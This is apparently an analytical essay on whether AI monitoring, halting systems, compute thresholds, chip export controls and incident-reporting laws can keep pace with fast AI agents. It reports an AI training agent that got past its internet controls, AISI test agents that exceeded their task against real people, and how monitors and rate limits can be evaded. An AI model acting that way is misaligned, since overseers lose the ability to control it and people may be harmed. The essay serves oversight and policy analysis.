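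AISI is mainly concerned with agents that do things their users did not ask for. Misuse is somewhat different, because an agent carrying out a fraud is following orders and may have no reason to hide the plan from a monitor. But the criminal does have a reason to hide it and can give the agent a false explanation, as the Chinese attackers did, so the agent may honestly report reasoning that is based on a lie.

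A monitor can prevent harm only if it finishes before the harmful action takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines activity without delaying it, from blocking measures, which can stop an action before it happens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines monitoring with blocking safeguards. A blocking check that takes one second adds about 5% to a 19-second decision, but about 77% to a decision in GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode, which takes 1.3 seconds. A company that speeds up its agents therefore has to speed up its monitors too.

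OpenAI's staged system, as the company described it in August, aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff then had up to another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and had to pause the activity if they could not. At the average speed CrowdStrike reports, a criminal intruder would have reached a second system before an alert that took the full 30 minutes. Both periods are maximums, so OpenAI could respond much faster.

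### Who checks the monitor?

Outsiders have had only limited opportunities to check the companies' monitoring. In October 2026, METR researchers published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

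Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Since then, Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to its employees' and no longer has a veto over what they publish, though it can still require narrow redactions. The review is about AI acting against its developer's wishes, so it isn't evidence of how well Anthropic detects customers who misuse Claude. Still, the discrepancy between the public and private evidence is a reason to want outside checks on the monitoring of both AI and customers.

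Government testers can have gaps in their monitoring too. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute then added live monitoring of tests and tightened controls on internet access. Monitoring techniques are still new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that researchers know little about how well many of them work.

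Overseers can test a monitor by inserting known harmful decisions among the real ones and counting how many it catches. If it catches 95 of 100, the true detection rate is probably between about 89% and 98%, provided the planted cases resemble real ones. They may not, because the people who plant them can include only the tricks they have thought of. Random human audits help because they can find harm that no monitor flagged.

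### Which parts of the response can machines shorten?

In an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, stopping an AI agent took much longer than detecting what it had done. During training, the agent found a gap in the controls on its internet access and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

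The response took about 162 minutes, over 90% of it after someone had acknowledged the alert. Instant detection would have saved 12 minutes, while a working automatic stop could have saved more than two hours.

In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping work on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how. A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because this software keeps temporary copies of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all such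 requests until Control Room is working again.

If staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, a system like this would have ended the incident in under 16 minutes. But a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode could make about 26 more decisions in 35 seconds, and a thousand copies could make 26,000. Stopping the model also does not undo commands it has already sent to other computers. The system covers OpenAI's research, while the company's public services have separate means of shutting down.

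The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, and in June OpenAI's staff chose not to stop it. The rule OpenAI announced in August makes such hesitation less dangerous, because staff no longer have to be sure something is wrong before they pause the activity.

Machines can therefore speed up both detection and halting, but judging intent is harder to delegate to them. A scan of a company's network may come from an attacker or from a security tester the company hired. The monitor may never have seen the tester's contract, so someone has to ask the customer and check the answer. AI can speed up the gathering of evidence, as it did at Hugging Face, but whoever weighs that evidence must be able to question explanations that an attacker may have invented to deceive the machine.

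People should also decide penalties. A company can reverse a mistaken ten-minute pause with little harm, but a mistaken ban may cost a business its income, and a mistaken report to the police may lead to an arrest. The person affected needs to be able to appeal to someone who can consider new facts and answer for the decision.

None of this has to slow the response if a monitor halts the activity before people review it. Response time ends when the harmful act stops, so the monitor can pause a suspicious job within seconds and leave people hours to investigate. The five-second pause in the flash crash followed this order. People also have less to review than the number of decisions suggests, because they judge accounts rather than individual actions, and Anthropic's cases of misuse came to only about two a day.

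## Can chip controls and AI laws keep pace with faster hardware?

OpenAI built its monitors and its halting system voluntarily. Governments can require such measures or limit the computing power that AI runs on. The main AI laws of the European Union and California apply to developers who train models with more than a set amount of computation. American export controls are meant to keep the fastest chips out of China. None of these rules limits how many decisions an AI system may make per second.

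### What a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is an amount or rate of computation above which legal duties or licence requirements apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

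An H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the precision common in training, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that. Training with $C$ operations on $N$ chips therefore takes:

$$t = \frac{C}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times N}\ \text{seconds}$$

With 10,000 chips, $10^{25}$ operations take 29 days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the bill is about $14 million.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend compute thresholds as objective and usable early. Anyone with the records can count operations, and a regulator can act before training ends. A test for dangerous abilities may miss one that nobody thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the threshold to stop training, not just trigger paperwork. One of the eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most powerful AI.

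The European and Californian thresholds count the total operations used to train a model, not operations per second. A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations falls under neither law, even if its users run a million copies at once, while a model trained with $10^{26}$ falls under the European law even if it has few users.

A law limiting the decision rate would have to count tokens or actions per second while a model is in use. Almost no law outside financial markets does this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came fairly close, because it required companies to report any computing cluster capable of $10^{20}$ operations per second. But it required only a report, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

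### Why fixed thresholds wear out

Cheaper computing brings more models over a fixed threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above $10^{25}$ operations. Cheaper computing also gives regulators less time. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of a Huawei site equivalent to 81,000 H100s. At about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 could do $10^{25}$ operations in about six hours, by the formula above. The AI Act gives a developer up to two weeks to tell the European Commission that a model has met or will meet the threshold.

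Better algorithms have the opposite effect and let capable models slip under the threshold. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If $C_0$ operations were enough at the start, then after $m$ months a developer needs only:

$$C = C_0 \times 2^{-m/8}$$

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. By this estimate, a developer in December 2026 could use about $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations to match a model that needed $10^{25}$ three years earlier, a 23-fold reduction. The estimate is rough, since Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the time the required computation takes to halve. That range would put the reduction between 6-fold and about 150-fold.

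Developers can also improve results by using more computation when the model runs, for instance by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. The AI Act counts computation that improves a model before release, including generating training data, but not the computation customers use afterwards, which can be very large. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token. If all the world's providers ran such models at the roughly 5 billion tokens per second mentioned earlier, they would together perform $10^{25}$ operations in under three hours.

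### Chip export controls since 2022

Export controls do measure speed, as the MTOPS limits did in the 1990s. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Its measure, which it later named total processing performance (TPP), is:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

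Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. The first rule covered only chips that reached 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia therefore cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 rule. It dropped the test for link speed and added one for performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that companies could not get around the rule by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the changes as closing loopholes and says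 the press expected further updates at least once a year.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's and just under one of the new limits, 2,400. But the H20 read its memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35, and memory speed limits how fast a model produces tokens when few users share a chip. Reading the 140 gigabytes of parameters in Erdil's example would take 35 milliseconds on the H20 and 41.8 on the H100. A single copy of the model could therefore decide slightly faster on the H20, even though that chip complied with the rule.

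The H20 was much worse than the H100 at serving many users at once. An H100 can handle about 295 requests together before arithmetic slows them down, and an H20 only about 37. So the rule greatly reduced how many decisions each chip could support and its value for training, but not the speed of a single copy of a model. Officials later restricted memory too, controlling exports of the fastest memory chips in December 2024 and requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025.

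American policy then changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model parameters. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20. |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| July 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 after all. |
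| January 2026 | It allows case-by-case licences for the much faster H200. |
| May 2026 | It tells exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licences. |
| November 2026 | It requires licences for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies. |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must check each shipment, though it may test a sample, and the buyer must screen remote users. The new TPP limit is more than four times the October 2022 limit, but chips below it still need a licence, unlike computers below the old MTOPS limit.

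Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

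The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800. By Epoch AI's throughput estimate, that many chips could make up to 1,800 decisions per second. This may be the closest thing in current law to a cap on a group's total decision rate, but it depends on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of what the customer does.

China itself imposes some of the present restrictions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Nvidia announced that month, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them to China.

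### What the controls have achieved

The controls have probably held down the amount of AI computing in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in the country. They put it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

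Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and say that export controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of catching up. A major bottleneck is the fast memory beside an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable fast memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from 3-fold to 9-fold.

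Domestic chips are only part of China's supply, though. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, ServerNews, a Russian technology site, relayed a South China Morning Post report that remote access would give Chinese users the equivalent of another million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. The November rule may reduce that access. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays reporting by The Information that the Chinese company Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips abroad and has already dropped a $150 million deal for more in Indonesia.

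Supporters of the controls want to preserve this gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. That is a reasonable argument about competition between states, but misuse by individuals depends more on which models they can get and how much hardware they need.

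On that measure, the controls have caused a delay of months. Most of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best ones trailed the best closed models by four months overall in May 2026 and by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that, while the controls were in force, the gap narrowed from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months for two Chinese models. It could widen again. Parekh reports that DeepSeek researchers expected a gap of about nine months if American companies fully stopped Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs.

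A six-month lag is long enough to be useful. The median organisation patches a flaw in 43 days, so defenders who use the strongest closed models to find flaws could fix many of them before an equally capable model is free to download. But they would have to start early. Epoch AI found that the downloadable GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

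Misuse also does not require a large share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's throughput estimate, scaled to Horinger's H100-equivalents, implies that Horinger alone could support up to 190,000 decisions per second if Huawei's chips serve models as efficiently as Nvidia's. Eight Blackwell chips could support up to 47 per second, or about four million a day. Export controls aimed at a national industry will not keep eight chips from a criminal who can rent them.

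### Could someone limit the speed of AI directly?

AI providers already do so. They cap how many requests and tokens each account may use per minute, mainly to share out their hardware and prevent surprise bills. A common method gives each account an allowance of $B$ requests that refills at $r$ requests per second. Someone with $k$ accounts can then make at most this many requests in $t$ seconds:

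$$n = k\,(B + rt)$$

A limit of 1,000 requests per minute would have reduced the LLMjacking campaign described earlier from nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes to a few thousand. But an attacker can get around such a limit by raising $k$ instead of $r$. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from Claude. That averages fewer than 700 requests per account, which a small business could easily make.

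Rate limits depend on identity checks. OpenAI has required some business customers to verify their organisation with a government identity document before using certain models. Criminals can get around such checks by buying stolen accounts or recruiting people with documents that will pass. Strict checks also burden honest users, including people in countries whose documents the provider does not accept.

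Cloud companies could check the people who rent chips from them. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report foreigners who train large models, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office a year later. The 2026 export rules require some checks of remote users, to identify customers who are from restricted countries or on government blacklists. These checks would not flag a fraudster who rents eight chips, has an address in an unrestricted country and is not on a blacklist.

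Provider and cloud checks don't apply when people run a downloaded model on their own computers, because no company handles their requests. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. Developers can train a downloadable model to refuse harmful requests, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that no laboratory can enforce a safeguard after the download. It also reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks.

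A control built into a chip would still work on private premises. The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options: inspections, statements by the company that holds the chips, and signals that reveal a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing.

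Location signals rely on the speed of light. If a trusted server sends a chip a challenge and receives the answer after $t$ seconds, the chip can be no further away than:

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. An answer within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow network can make a legitimately located chip seem too far away, but no network can make a chip seem closer than it is, provided the secret key that signs the answer stays inside the chip.

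Congress was considering the Chip Security Act in late 2026 as part of the annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version gives the government up to a year to require location-verification mechanisms and allows "periodic" inspections, which would let a smuggler return the chips before a scheduled visit. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors faced the same problem with scheduled visits and turned to random ones at short notice. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show how it is being used, as American officials found when they visited exported computers in the 1990s.

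Controls on how chips are used are further from deployment. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop after a set number of operations unless they receive a new licence, and chips that exchange data quickly only within a small fixed group. They acknowledge that some of these designs are not ready. Fixed groups would obstruct the training of a large model, which needs thousands of connected chips, but would barely hinder a fraudster running many independent copies of a model. An expiring licence would hinder the fraudster more if the issuing authority could learn of the fraud. Attackers who broke into the licensing system could also switch off honest users' computers.

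Even a perfect design would cover only new chips. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, chips already in use when the rule begins would provide 29% of the total after one year and 9% after two. Their share would fall quickly, but the old chips would keep working until they wore out.

### Legal clocks and machine clocks

Several laws set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The table shows how many decisions one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol could make in each of these periods at standard speed, taking 19 seconds per decision.

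| Period | Length | Decisions by one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a criminal intruder to reach a second system | 29 minutes | about 90 |
| Incident report in New York | 72 hours | 14,000 |
| Incident report in California | 15 days | 68,000 |
| Time between audits in Illinois | 1 year | 1.7 million |

The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, which may be long after it begins. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, nine days after it started and a week after Hugging Face had ended it. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August.

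Lawmakers did not write these laws to stop attacks in progress, so it would be unfair to judge them by that standard. A report lets officials warn other companies and notice patterns, and an audit can reveal a company's faulty off switch before anyone needs it. The yearly audit is slow even for this purpose. OpenAI's strongest public model changed from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra within about two months in 2026, so an auditor who came once a year could miss a model.

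The laws also cover a narrow range of harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A fraud that took $500 from each of a million people would total $500 million, which is below the damage threshold. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 would probably not have required a report either.

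The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to build quick defences of their own. But the Commission has to gather evidence and hear the company's reply, so it cannot intervene instantly.

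### The human-oversight duty in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to regulating how people control a running system. It requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for problems, disregard its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. They must also be aware of their own tendency to trust machines too much. When a system identifies someone from a face or other bodily features, two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

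The duty was meant to apply from August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for the stop button to work, while European rules for trading firms require an alarm within five seconds. Many agents fall outside Article 14 because the high-risk category is mostly limited to listed uses such as hiring, education and policing. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the act gives malicious misuse relatively little attention, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires much more. Developers that follow the code agree, for example, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

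### Proposed cures for slow law

The AI Act illustrates the pacing problem, the lag of law behind technology. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The first high-risk rules are scheduled to apply six years and eight months after the proposal. If AI capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, it would increase about 3,500-fold in that time.

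Legal scholars and policymakers have suggested several ways to keep the law current, including rules that update automatically. A legislature could tie a threshold to the largest models in existence, or lower it as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting it whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computation. But a formula may track the wrong thing. If the EU had halved its threshold every eight months since December 2023, the limit would now be about $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which cost roughly $600,000 at the prices assumed above. Many start-ups and some universities would have to follow rules meant for the largest developers. A threshold tied to the largest models would instead rise as they grew, and would exempt models that are still as dangerous as when they were regulated.

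Legislators can also give laws an expiry date, which forces them to reconsider the rules. This removes outdated rules, but also useful ones when politicians cannot agree to renew them. In July 2023, the US Congress let its programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists expire, and federal inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 high-risk sites.

Legislatures can also set the goal and leave the details to a regulator or standards body. The AI Act lets the Commission change the $10^{25}$ threshold without a new law. American export officials can move even faster because the law exempts their rules from advance public comment. They made the November 2026 rule public only three days before it took effect. The usual objections are that the public has less control over officials than over legislators and that industry may dominate the technical work, a concern *Regulating AI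 Agents* raises about European standards. Export officials who can tighten a rule in three days can loosen it just as fast, so a company planning a data centre or a government relying on the controls cannot know what the rule will be next year.

Liability rules do not need to be updated as hardware gets faster. If developers had to pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented, they would have a reason to speed up their monitors whenever they sped up their models, and officials would not need to set a numerical threshold. A bank that lost money to an AI-run fraud could sue over the lack of a safeguard that no regulator had thought to require. But the victim would first have to find out which model the criminal used, and there might be no record of that if the criminal had run a downloaded model at home. The victim would then have to persuade a court to blame the company for a crime that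 someone else chose to commit.
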